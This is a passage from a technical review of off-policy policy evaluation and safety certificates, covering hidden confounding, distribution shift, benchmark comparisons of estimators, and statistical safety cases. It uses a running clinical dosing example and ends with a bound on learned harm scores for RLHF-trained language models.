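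In the example, let p be the harm rate among patients who got the strong dose, which is 0.02, and let q be the rate that the other patients would have had with it. The model implies that the odds of q are at most Γ times the odds of p. Since the two groups are equally large, the target policy's cost is (p + q)/2. For an unlimited log, this gives:

| Γ | Upper bound on the target policy's cost |
|---|---|
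| 1 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.065 |
| 81 | 0.32 |

The policy passes for any Γ up to about 4.3. The true Γ is 81, because the odds of a strong dose are 9 to 1 for a robust patient and 1 to 9 for a frail one. At that value the bound is 0.32 and the result is No Solution Found. An analyst might think it generous to assume that clinicians' hidden knowledge could quadruple the odds, and she would then certify a policy whose cost is 0.06. She can compare Γ with the influence of the variables she recorded, but the log does not limit how much influence an unrecorded variable could have.

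Namkoong and colleagues extend the model to several actions and to sequences of decisions. When a hidden cause can affect every decision, even a small influence at each one can create a bias that grows exponentially with the horizon. If each one-step ratio is wrong by 10%, the product over 20 steps can be wrong by a factor of 6.7, which turns a cost of 0.02 into 0.13. They conclude that one can almost always question the validity of off-policy evaluation in this setting.

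They therefore also study a case where the hidden cause affects only one decision. In the sepsis example, they assume that unrecorded factors mainly affect whether the patient gets antibiotics on arrival, and that the staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The method finds the policy's worst-case value by solving an optimization problem, and works for long episodes with continuous states. On simulations of sepsis care and of developmental treatment for autistic children, it gave informative bounds for meaningful amounts of hidden influence and showed that some conclusions were not robust. A simpler bound became uninformative even when there was almost no hidden influence.

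They use the word "certificate" in a different sense, since their certificates of robustness give the strength a hidden cause would need to overturn a conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the bound converges to the right value as the log grows, so an analyst who also wants an error probability of at most δ has to add a margin for the finite log. In 2020 Kallus and Zhou published a method for evaluating policies over infinite horizons despite hidden causes. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) covers the related task of choosing a policy.

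### Proxies, mediators and instruments

Sometimes the log contains an imperfect sign of the hidden cause. Suppose it records weak grip, which 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones have. Treating weak grip as frailty gives an estimated cost of 0.027, only a little better than ignoring grip. But if the analyst knows the 80% and 20%, and grip is linked to the dose and the harm only through frailty, she can use the share of patients with weak grip in each dose and outcome group to calculate the share who are frail.

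Among patients who got the strong dose, 1.06% had a weak grip and came to harm, and 0.94% had a normal grip and came to harm. If f and r are the shares that were frail and harmed, and robust and harmed, then

0.8f + 0.2r = 0.0106 and 0.2f + 0.8r = 0.0094

which gives f = 0.011 and r = 0.009. The same calculation on grip alone shows that 10% of the recipients were frail, compared with 50% of all patients. So the harm rate is 0.11 for frail patients and 0.01 for robust ones, and the target policy's cost is 0.06.

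The answer is very sensitive to the assumed accuracy of the proxy. If the analyst believes that 90% of frail and 10% of robust patients have a weak grip, the same log gives 0.033, and the policy passes. A weak proxy also magnifies chance errors, because the calculation divides by the difference between the two percentages, which is then small. Methods with two or more proxies can work without knowing these percentages in advance, but the proxies must be linked to the hidden cause strongly enough and in the right way, and the analyst has to justify this from knowledge of the clinic.

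For sequences of decisions, later observations and actions can serve as proxies for the current hidden state. Evaluation with these proxies may still take exponentially many episodes when the behavior policy depends on its own history, as Jajoo's corridor example illustrates. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) addresses problems where the state is only partly visible and hidden causes influence the logged decisions.

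Mediators are recorded steps between the action and the harm. In a variant of the example, harm can occur only if the drug reaches a high level in the blood. It does so in 90% of patients after a strong dose and 30% after a weak one, whether or not they are frail. At a high level, 1% of robust patients and 11% of frail patients are harmed. The target policy's cost is then 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054, but ordinary reweighting estimates it as 0.018.

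The analyst can recover 0.054 in two steps. She first uses the log to estimate the effect of the dose on the drug level, which frailty doesn't distort. She then measures the harm rate at a high level separately for each dose. Among patients with a high level, 2% of those on the strong dose come to harm, compared with 10% of those on the weak dose, who are mostly frail. Half of all patients got each dose, so the average is 6%, and 90% of that is 5.4%.

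This depends on two assumptions that we cannot fully check from the log. The dose must cause harm only through the drug level, and frailty must not affect the drug level. If frail patients clear the drug more slowly, as one might expect, the second assumption fails and the result is biased.

An instrument is something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. If a clinic ran out of weak doses on random days, the shortage would be an instrument. Everyone would get the strong dose on those days, and the harm rate would be 6%. If the shortage changed the dose for only some patients, comparing shortage days with other days would show the effect on those patients, and extending it to the rest would require another assumption. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) uses instruments for off-policy evaluation.

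A randomized experiment does not need these assumptions. If the clinic gave the strong dose to 500 randomly chosen patients, about 30 would come to harm, compared with the 10 estimated from the log, so a fairly small trial would reveal the error. But those 30 patients would suffer the kind of harm that evaluating the policy from records was meant to avoid.

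## When deployment differs from the logs

A certificate applies to the environment that produced the log, but people use the policy later, and often somewhere else. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the importance weights only if they stay the same. If a transition has probability P in the logged environment and P′ in the new one, the weight for that step needs an extra factor of P′/P, which can't be determined from the log.

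### Four kinds of change

The simplest change is in the mix of patients. Suppose a tenth of logged patients are over 70, and the target policy harms 11% of them and 1% of the others, so its expected cost is 0.02. In a hospital where half the patients are over 70, its expected cost is 0.06. This violates the assumption that new episodes start from the same distribution as logged ones. If the log records age and the analyst knows the new proportions, she can correct for this by weighting each older patient by 5 and each younger one by 0.56.

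Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, call this covariate shift. They contrast it with concept drift, where people with the same records come to respond differently to the same action, as when bacteria become resistant to a drug. Concept drift breaks the premise that the environment responds as it did when the data were logged. Reweighting can't correct for it because the log contains no examples of the new response.

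The environment can also drift during logging. The average over the logged episodes then reflects a mixture of past conditions.

Finally, people may react to the new policy. Patients who trust a new calculator may check their blood sugar less often. The environment then depends on the policy, so even a perfect record of current conditions would not show the change.

More data from the old environment only make the estimate of the cost in that environment more precise. *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) gives an error bound for policy evaluation in which one term shrinks as the log grows, but another term, the size of the shift, does not shrink.

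Small changes at each step also add up, as a model's errors do. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) considers a new environment in which at most a fraction ε of the next state's probability has shifted, for every state and action. A policy's total reward then changes by at most 2γR_max ε/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward per step, and the same bound holds for costs. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step and ε = 0.001, the bound is 19.8, and the largest possible total cost is 100.

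### The worst cost within a given distance

Distributionally robust evaluation replaces the expected cost in the logged environment with the highest expected cost in any environment close to it. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P_0 is the distribution of the target policy's episodes in the logged environment and P is their distribution in another, the divergence is

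D(P‖P_0) = Σ_τ P(τ) ln( P(τ) / P_0(τ) )

It is zero when the two are the same. The KL ball of radius ρ contains every P with D(P‖P_0) ≤ ρ. (Papers often write the radius as δ, which here is the error probability.) Searching all these distributions looks impossible, but the problem reduces to a search over one positive number α:

worst-case cost = min over α of { α ln E_0[exp(C/α)] + αρ }

In this dual formula, E_0 is the average over the target policy's episodes in the logged environment. The worst environment multiplies each episode's probability by a factor proportional to exp(C/α), which makes high-cost episodes more common.

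In the running example, where an episode has cost 1 with probability 0.02, the best α at ρ = 0.05 is about 0.70. The average of exp(C/α) is then 1.063, and the formula gives 0.043 + 0.035 = 0.078. In the worst environment, harmful episodes are 3.9 times as common and harmless ones are slightly rarer.

| Radius ρ | Worst-case harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 4.3% |
| 0.05 | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% |
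| 0.2 | 15.9% |

The policy meets the 5% limit in the logged environment but fails to meet it at any radius above about 0.016. These radii limit the divergence over a whole episode. When only the dynamics change, an episode's divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so a radius of 0.05 over 20 decisions allows only about 0.0025 per decision.

The analyst doesn't know the true rate of 0.02, but she can apply the same calculation to an upper confidence bound, because the worst-case rate rises with the logged rate. If the bound is exact, the resulting certificate is exact for every environment in the ball. At T = 5 with 10,000 episodes, the bound rises from 0.0495 to 0.131 at ρ = 0.05. Certifying the policy at ρ = 0.01 requires a logged-rate bound of at most 0.025, which takes about 127,000 episodes, compared with 9,800 at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.05 the logged-rate bound must be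 at most 0.0081. That is below the true rate, so a valid procedure would almost always return No Solution Found, however long the log.

Another way to measure closeness is to limit how much more common any kind of episode can become in the new environment. If the limit is k times, the worst expected cost is the average cost of the worst 1/k of episodes, which is a CVaR. The CVaR certificates described earlier therefore cover this kind of shift. In the example, the policy meets the cost limit for k up to 2.5.

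Both sets are seriously limited because they contain only reweightings of the logged outcomes. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, point out that a KL ball excludes distributions with different possible outcomes. If an analyst centers the ball on a log that contains no harm, the worst-case harm rate is zero at every radius.

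Some methods use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If new patients' blood sugar differs from that of logged patients by an average of 5 units, and each unit raises the probability of harm by at most 0.002, the cost rises by at most 0.01. This bound can cover blood sugar levels that never occurred in the log, but the analyst has to justify the limit of 0.002, and the computation is usually harder.

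### Estimating the worst case for one decision

The dual formula needs only the average of exp(C/α) under the target policy, which can be estimated by importance sampling. Blanchet and colleagues use self-normalized weights and then search for the best α. If ordinary weights are used instead and average less than e^(−ρ), the expression falls without limit as α grows, so the estimated worst-case cost is minus infinity. In the running example at T = 10 and ρ = 0.05, this would happen in about a third of logs. The self-normalized estimate is accurate for large logs, but any margin built on it is approximate. The estimate also tends to be slightly too low for costs, because the search tends to pick values of α where it is low by chance.

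Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, handle logs with unknown action probabilities. They first make a rough estimate of the best α, then fit two models at that value, so their doubly robust estimate doesn't need a separate outcome model for every α.

In simulations with five actions and radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the method was more accurate than self-normalized weighting in every setting when the logs were large enough. With at least 10,000 records, it did about as well using estimated action probabilities as methods given the true ones. It could be less stable than self-normalized weighting when the log was small, the probabilities were unknown and the radius was large.

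Blanchet and colleagues also tried robust learning on a real change of population, using data from an experiment on 180,002 Michigan households. About 44% of the households, chosen at random, got a letter encouraging people to vote. For each of the 101 cities in turn, they trained a policy for choosing letters on the other 100 and tested it on that city. The reward was 1 for a vote, minus a set cost for each action, including sending nothing. The 5th percentile of city scores was −0.110 for the ordinary policy and −0.068 for a robust policy with a radius of 0.3. Average scores were similar. With a radius of 0.4, one robust policy sent almost nobody a letter, because sending nothing had the least variable reward. The test shows that robust training can reduce bad results in new places, but it did not measure how often a certificate would have held there.

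Most of the newest work improves the estimates or extends them to new problems. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) proves that the learned policy's shortfall from the best worst-case value can shrink faster than 1/√n under a condition on how clearly the best action beats the others. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) develops doubly robust estimates for setting prices. *OTROPE* (2026) applies optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, to evaluating language models. In its simulations, the estimates needed more labeled data to stabilize under the largest shifts.

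### Shifts in sequences of decisions

A robust Markov decision process replaces each transition probability with a set of possible ones. For example, *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) defines a KL ball around the next-state distribution for every step, state and action. The standard assumption, called rectangularity, is that the environment can shift independently for each state and action, so the worst-case value satisfies a Bellman equation.

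Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let the probability of each next state change by a factor between 1/Λ and Λ. For costs, the worst-case equation is

Q(s,a) = c + γ × [ (1/Λ) × E[V(s')] + (1 − 1/Λ) × CVaR[V(s')] ]

where the CVaR is over the worst share 1/(Λ + 1) of next states. Suppose a dose leads to a low state with probability 0.1, where the remaining cost is 0.11, and otherwise to a steady state, where it is 0.01. The average is 0.02. With Λ = 2 and no discounting, the CVaR over the worst third is 0.04, so the worst case is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.03. This is the cost when the low state becomes twice as likely.

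The problem is hard even if the target policy produced the log, because in the worst environment the policy reaches states it rarely visits in the logged one. Bennett and colleagues therefore estimate the worst-case Q, the density ratio in the worst environment and a threshold for the CVaR. If some of these estimates are wrong, the bounds become wider but remain valid in large samples. The same model covers hidden causes that arise afresh at each step.

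Rectangularity can make the bound very loose. Suppose harm requires three bad steps in a row, each with probability 0.27, so the harm rate is about 0.02. With Λ = 2, each probability can double, and the worst-case harm rate is 0.157. That figure may be far too pessimistic if a single cause, such as a worn pump, affects all the steps in a limited way. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) notes that such sets can be overly conservative when there are many states, since each state and action gets its own worst case.

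A weaker assumption is that shifts are independent across states but not across the actions in each state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with a KL set, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴ p ε²) samples from a simulator, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and p is the smallest transition probability. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, p = 0.01 and ε = 1, on a scale where the largest total is 10, this is about 20 million samples before constants. The number grows as p shrinks, which is a problem when the rarest transition is the harmful one.

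A method called "robust" may guard against the limited size of the log, a change at deployment, or both. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a range of transition probabilities that contains the logged environment's true probabilities with high probability, and blocks actions whose worst-case risk is too high. This covers the limited size of the log but not a later shift. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers both by taking the worst case over the environments that could have produced the log and over possible shifts from each one.

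### Using knowledge about the shift

An analyst who knows what kind of change to expect can get a much tighter bound. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method by Giguere and colleagues for classifiers used on a population whose demographic proportions differ from those of the original one. The user supplies the new proportions, or a range for each, and the safety test bounds the classifier's unfairness in the new population.

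The same idea works for the older patients. If they make up 10% to 30% of patients in the new hospital, the highest cost is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.11 = 0.04, and the policy stays within the limit as long as their share is at most 40%. A KL ball that includes the 40% hospital needs a radius of 0.31. It also includes every other change of the same size, so it allows a harm rate of about 20%. The share-based bound holds only if the harm rate within each age group stays the same, and *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (2022) argues that needing the proportions or ranges in advance limits the method's use.

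When conditions drift over time, an analyst can forecast the target policy's performance. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) uses per-decision importance sampling to estimate how the policy would have performed in each past episode, then fits a trend to the estimates and extends it to the next episode. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) bounds the forecast with a wild bootstrap, which resamples by randomly flipping the signs of the errors around the trend.

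Suppose the target policy's harm rate would have been 1%, 3% and 5% in three successive years. The average is 3%, which meets the limit, but a straight line through the three rates gives 7% for the next year. If the three yearly estimates are equally precise, the variance of this forecast is seven times that of their average. Extrapolating the trend doesn't require a model of the environment, but it can't predict a sudden change such as a new type of insulin.

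Estimating how people react to a policy requires data from more than one policy. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) builds a different set of possible environments for each price, because customers respond to the price. The radius of each set depends partly on how far a possible price can be from the nearest price in the data, so a log with only one price gives wide sets.

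A simpler approach is to state how much the results may change in deployment and require the policy to pass by at least that much. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules for ordering stock, and replays each rule on past demand. It assumes that the average saving in deployment differs from the average saving in replay by at most ξ. It uses a new rule only if the lower confidence bound on the rule's saving over a reference rule is at least ξ. Otherwise, it uses a rule that has already passed or the reference rule. If the bound is a saving of $400 a month and ξ is $500, the new rule fails. More replays can raise the bound toward the average saving in replay, but they don't reduce ξ.

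The certificate also requires the confidence bounds to stay valid even though the language model sees earlier replay results before writing the next rule. In 30 simulated cases, the trained model's rules beat the best of five standard rules 83% of the time over the following 30 days, compared with 43% before training. These percentages don't measure whether the savings stayed within the budget.

### Choosing the size of the shift

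All these methods require someone to choose a number or a range that the log doesn't determine. Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of radius "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure". One of their two suggestions is to pick the largest radius whose loss of expected reward the user will accept, treating that loss like an insurance premium. This makes sense for choosing a policy but not for certifying its cost, because the loss a user will accept has no bearing on how much the environment will change.

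The other guide is the size of past shifts. In the voting data, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the training cities and estimated the divergence between those and the rest. About 90% of the 100 estimates were below 0.2. But each estimate compares a pool of about 20 cities with the others, while the policy is used in a single city. Pooling averages out differences between cities, so I expect a single city to differ more from the training cities than these estimates suggest.

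Newer methods set the radius by checking how often it would have been large enough. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of the forecast error and uses it as the starting radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tries a range of radii and picks one based on how often the resulting bound held, instead of average loss. If no bound held often enough, it doubles the largest radius and tries again. InvEvolve's options for setting ξ include quantiles of past data.

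These methods assume that the next shift will resemble earlier ones. If it does, a radius equal to the largest of 19 past shifts covers the next one 95% of the time, by the rank argument behind conformal prediction. Few organizations have records of 19 comparable deployments, and past shifts are weak evidence of how people will react to a policy that nobody has used. The chance that the shift exceeds the radius adds to δ, so a certificate with δ = 0.05 and a radius that is large enough 90% of the time can be wrong up to 15% of the time.

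An analyst can report the largest radius at which the policy still passes, which avoids having to choose one. In the running example this is 0.016 if she knows the true harm rate, and less if she has only an upper bound. She can compare this radius with a familiar change, since 0.016 is about the divergence produced when the share of patients over 70 rises from 10% to 16%. The hospital can then judge whether its patients, equipment and habits are likely to change by more than that.

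## How accurate the estimates and intervals are in tests

Learning a policy's true cost requires running it, so researchers test off-policy evaluation in simulators. They log episodes under a behavior policy, estimate a target policy's value from the log alone, and then run the target policy in the simulator many times to learn its true value. They repeat this with fresh logs because a single accurate estimate may be luck. In most of these tests, the value is expected reward, not cost.

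The tests use several measures:

- Error is the distance between the estimate and the true value, usually squared and averaged over logs.
- Rank correlation compares the order of several target policies by estimate with their true order. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated.
- Regret is how much worse the policy with the best estimate is than the truly best one. Regret@k uses the best of the k policies with the highest estimates.
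- Interval coverage is how often an interval contains the true value.
- Interval width is the distance between its two ends. An interval that runs from the lowest possible value to the highest always contains the truth, so coverage means little without width.

### Comparisons of estimators

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, with episodes of 2 to 1,000 decisions. Voloshin and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and ran the target policy 10,000 times to learn its value. The table shows how often some of the estimators came within 10% of the most accurate one, and the conditions under which Voloshin and colleagues recommend them.

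| Estimator | Near the best | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% | Models that cannot represent the environment |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% | Random environments, very different policies |
| Density ratios | 19.0% | Long episodes, similar policies |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% | Short episodes, similar policies |

Each estimator was near the best in fewer than a third of the conditions. Doubly robust estimates often did worse than the regressions they were built on when the log was small, the environment was random, or the analyst had to estimate the behavior policy. They did better with plenty of data or when the model was badly wrong. Fitting a model of the environment and simulating the target policy in it worked well in small problems with large logs, but was among the worst methods when the state was an image.

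On Enduro, a racing video game with 1,000 decisions per episode, no regression-based method was convincingly more accurate than simply using the average reward in the log as the estimate, even though that average ignores the target policy.

Voloshin and colleagues also tested whether long episodes or large differences between policies increase the error more. They measured mismatch as the largest one-step ratio raised to the power of the episode length T. Increasing this measure by lengthening the episodes made the error about 10 times as large, while a comparable increase from a larger one-step ratio made it about 100 times as large. The average squared importance weight can never exceed this measure, so the measure can be used in a bound, but that bound would treat the two cases alike. The factors of 10 and 100 come from one pair of scenarios and would probably differ in others.

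*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a standard set of harder tasks, mostly simulated robots and mazes. Each task has 10 to 96 target policies, so a test can measure how well a method ranks and selects policies as well as its error. In one half of DOPE, the logs cover the actions well and the target policies were trained on those same logs. In the other half, the logs come from sources such as random actions and human demonstrations, and the target policies often behave very differently from the logged behavior. DOPE doesn't supply the behavior policy's action probabilities, because many real systems don't record them.

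Papers from 2025 still use this setup. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) evaluates policies by stitching together simulated episodes. It tests ten target policies per task and measures error, rank correlation and regret. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) takes its measures and five comparison methods from DOPE.

*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) separates the effects of log size and policy mismatch more cleanly. For each of 50 tasks per domain, it fixes the environment and the target policy, then changes the behavior policy in steps, starting from the target policy itself. Smaller logs are the first episodes of larger ones, and every estimator gets the same logs, so a difference in error between methods can't come from one having an easier task or a more favorable log.

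### Choosing policies for a trial

Organizations often use off-policy estimates to make a shortlist, then try the shortlisted policies on real users. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that the usual measures of an estimator's quality can miss the risk of trying bad policies on users. They construct two estimators with the same squared error (11.3), the same rank correlation (0.413) and zero regret. One underestimates good policies. The other overestimates bad ones, so its shortlist contains worse policies and the trial exposes more users to them.

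Their alternative measure, SharpeRatio@k, borrows from finance. It takes the k policies with the highest estimates and computes

(true value of the best of them − value of the behavior policy) / (standard deviation of their true values)

The researchers tested the new measure on seven simulated control tasks with SCOPE-RL, their software for comparing estimators. They ran ten tests per task, each with ten candidate policies and a log of 10,000 episodes. With k = 5, the best estimator under the new measure differed from the best under rank correlation in 36 of the 70 tests, from the best under squared error in 42, and from the best under regret in 59.

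On mountain car, the best estimator depended on the measure. Density ratios did best on squared error and regret, but could be the worst choice for shortlists of more than three policies. Fitted Q evaluation did best on rank correlation. On SharpeRatio@k, per-decision importance sampling did best for four policies and fitted Q evaluation for seven. As in the earlier comparison, doubly robust methods did not consistently do best.

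SharpeRatio@k still doesn't measure harm directly, because the standard deviation also increases with differences among good policies. Suppose the current policy has a value of 10. A shortlist of nine policies worth 20 and one worth 8 scores 2.8, while a shortlist of five worth 20 and five worth 11 scores 2.2, even though none of its policies is worse than the current one. For a cost limit, counting the shortlisted policies that exceed the limit would be more useful.

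### Lower bounds during learning

An organization may also want to keep training a policy on new records and switch to it once a lower bound shows that it beats the current one. Radi, Hanna and colleagues tested this on mountain car in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022). In each of ten rounds, they collected 300 episodes from a partly trained policy, trained on 20 of them, and used the other 280 to compute a 95% bootstrap lower bound. The newly trained policy passed if the bound was above the average reward in the log. They tried three learning methods and three estimators, with 40 repetitions.

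Two of the learning methods produced policies that were better than the logged one. The model-based and weighted doubly robust bounds showed this improvement, by the fourth round for one of the methods, but the weighted importance sampling bound never did.

*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) extended the test to a simulated pendulum and to records of sepsis patients. The table gives the average error of the lower bound, measured against the policy's true value. Each range spans the results of the three learning methods.

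| Estimator | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 29 to 49 | 269 to 602 |
| Model-based | 8 to 23 | 19 to 33 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 6 to 18 | 55 to 307 |

The model-based estimator did much better here than in the comparison by Voloshin and colleagues, probably because these simulators are easy to model. In mountain car, the model had to predict only the next state, since the reward and the end of the episode follow from it. For sepsis, it also had to predict when a patient's record ends and whether the patient survives, and its bound did not detect an improvement. The weighted doubly robust bound rose above the clinicians' average, but the weighted importance sampling bound did not. Nobody knows the new policy's true value for these patients, so the test can't show which bound was right.

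A bound slightly above the true value is invalid even though its error is small. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that their bounds exceeded the true value no more often than the permitted 5%, but they note that the bootstrap has no guarantee for finite logs. Their procedure also repeats the test until a policy passes, so the chance of wrongly passing a policy grows with each round, even though each simulated round uses fresh test episodes. In the sepsis study they evaluated the policy 20 times on the same test data, which they acknowledge is a problem.

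### Coverage at longer horizons

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation*, tested intervals from a neural network trained on many simulated datasets. Given a new log, the network predicts a patient's average outcome under a new treatment policy without retraining. Each test used 1,000 logged patients and covered horizons of 2 to 10 decisions.

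The network's 95% intervals contained the true average about 90% of the time at every horizon and widened as the horizon grew. The intervals of IGC-Net, a competing method that has to be trained on each dataset, were far too narrow. They did not widen with the horizon, and in one setting they shrank.

The intervals had 90% coverage, so they missed about twice as often as the stated 5%. The shortfall is more serious than it looks, because the network's intervals also allow for variation between individual outcomes and should therefore contain the average more than 95% of the time.

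The error also grew as the target policy moved further from the behavior policy. Across three levels of mismatch, it rose from 0.53 to 0.56 standard deviations of the outcome for the network and from 0.55 to 0.62 for IGC-Net. Few logged patients will have followed any particular plan of ten decisions, so estimates for such a plan depend heavily on what the network learned from simulated data. Chen and colleagues warn that accuracy may fall when real data differ from those simulations.

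Approximate bounds built on importance weights can lose coverage much faster. In the running example, the t-test's 95% upper bound falls below the true cost in about a third of logs at T = 10 and about 77% at T = 20.

Steier suggests that a narrow interval centered above the current policy's value is a sign that deployment is safe. That is reasonable if tests under similar conditions have shown that the intervals have the stated coverage. Otherwise the interval may be narrow because the method leaves out most of the uncertainty, as with IGC-Net and the t-test.

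Measured coverage is also uncertain. With ten logs, a test finds no misses 60% of the time if the true coverage is 95%, and often finds none even if it is 90%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses 500 simulated logs to compare seven estimators of the value of a home-visiting program, so its coverage figures have a standard error of about one percentage point. It also reports how often intervals miss on each side. Certifying a cost limit requires this information because, if a 95% interval misses only by being too low, the true cost is above its upper end 5% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%.

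Jajoo simulated the two-lane corridor at six horizons from 4 to 24, with the number of episodes that theory requires for a 10% failure rate. Over 512 simulated datasets at each horizon, the best possible estimator failed 8.6% to 10.2% of the time, in line with the theory. The policies that produced the corridor's logs and DOPE's maze logs both remember their own history. But the mazes have no hidden lane, so good results there don't show that a method can handle logs like the corridor's.

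### What the tests miss about cost

The comparisons by Voloshin, Fu and Kiyohara and their colleagues all test how well estimators predict reward. Some smaller tests, such as the car-racing experiment by Le and colleagues, do this for cost. An estimator's rank on reward may not hold for rare harm.

Squared error can even favor an estimator that ignores the harm. In the modified running example, where harm is possible only after at least 18 As, the target policy's true cost is 0.068. With 10,000 episodes, importance sampling has a typical error of about 0.44. An estimator that always answers zero has an error of only 0.068, less than a sixth as large, but using it would mean approving every policy at any limit. Squared error can also make an optimistic model look too accurate if the model was fitted to data that contain no harm.

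Voloshin and colleagues found that methods based on long products of weights are sensitive to sparse rewards, and recommend shifting rewards so that they average about zero. This shift helps with reward but has little effect when harm is rare. In the original running example, it gives the same estimate as the doubly robust method with a perfect model, and lowers the variance by only about 2%.

Very large outcomes can also change which method is more accurate. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) compares a method that learns the whole distribution of rewards with one that learns only the average by minimizing squared error. The rewards came from a distribution with tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. In all 400 trials, the first method's estimate of the average was between −0.2 and 0.2, while many of the second method's estimates fell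 outside that range. But the distribution is symmetric, so a method can underweight extreme values on both sides and still get the average right. Costs are extreme on only one side, so underweighting those values would make a dangerous policy look safer.

Rare harm also makes the true value harder to measure. Fu and colleagues ran each target policy for at least 1,000 episodes. If harm occurs in one episode in 1,000, a set of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none, and the estimates would then be compared with a true value of zero. A test of cost estimates needs far more episodes, or a simulator simple enough to compute the cost exactly.

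An estimator that ranks policies perfectly can still certify unsafe ones. Suppose the cost limit is 0.05, four policies have true costs of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and an estimator always reports half the true cost. Its rank correlation is 1 and its regret is zero, but all four estimates are below the limit, so the two unsafe policies pass. Overestimating costs would only cause safe policies to be rejected, but squared error weights overestimates and underestimates equally.

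Average coverage across environments is not enough either. If a bound fails half the time in one environment and never in nine others, its average error rate is 5%, but an analyst working in the first environment still faces a 50% error rate. A useful test would therefore include policies whose cost is slightly above the limit, rare harm and long episodes, and report the share of logs on which each unsafe policy passes, along with how often safe policies pass.

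## Statistical certificates as evidence that an AI system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Strigini (2025), sensible rules for highly critical computer systems require a demonstration that harm is unlikely enough before anyone may operate them.

A certificate from logged data can support one step of the argument that a system is safe. For an insulin calculator, the step might be that dangerously low blood sugar occurs on at most one day in twenty. The hospital must still argue that this rate is acceptable and that the certificate's premises hold. The table adds two premises to the seven listed at the start. The log must be complete and genuine, and the deployed policy must be the one the analyst tested.

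| Premise | What can support it | Is the log enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Known action probabilities | The behavior policy's code | Only for an estimate |
| Support | The code, and counts of logged actions | Partly |
| No hidden causes | Proof that someone randomized the actions | No |
| A bound that errs at most δ of the time | A mathematical proof, or simulations | No |
| A target policy chosen before the test | A dated record of every candidate | No |
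| An unchanged environment | Past changes, and monitoring after release | No |
| A cost that measures the harm | The judgment of the people affected | No |
| A complete and genuine log | Storage that the developer can't edit | No |
| The tested policy is the deployed one | Matching software versions | No |

Doubts about these premises limit the value of a small δ. If there is a 5% chance that a hidden cause distorts the log, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 only reduces the maximum chance of a wrong certificate from about 6% to about 5%.

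### A bound on a learned harm score

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply a Seldonian safety test to language models. Developers often train these models on human comparisons between pairs of answers. The method uses the comparisons to train two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The cost model assumes that people judge answer y to a prompt x more harmful than answer y' with probability

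1 / (1 + exp(C(x,y') − C(x,y)))

The method then trains the language model for reward, subject to a deliberately pessimistic limit on cost. For the safety test, the trained model answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test bounds the average score. The test needs no importance weights because the new model can generate answers without any user seeing them.

The certificate bounds the average score, which can differ from the actual harm. The cost model may score a harmful answer as harmless, and training the language model against it can make such answers more common. A low average score can also hide rare harm.

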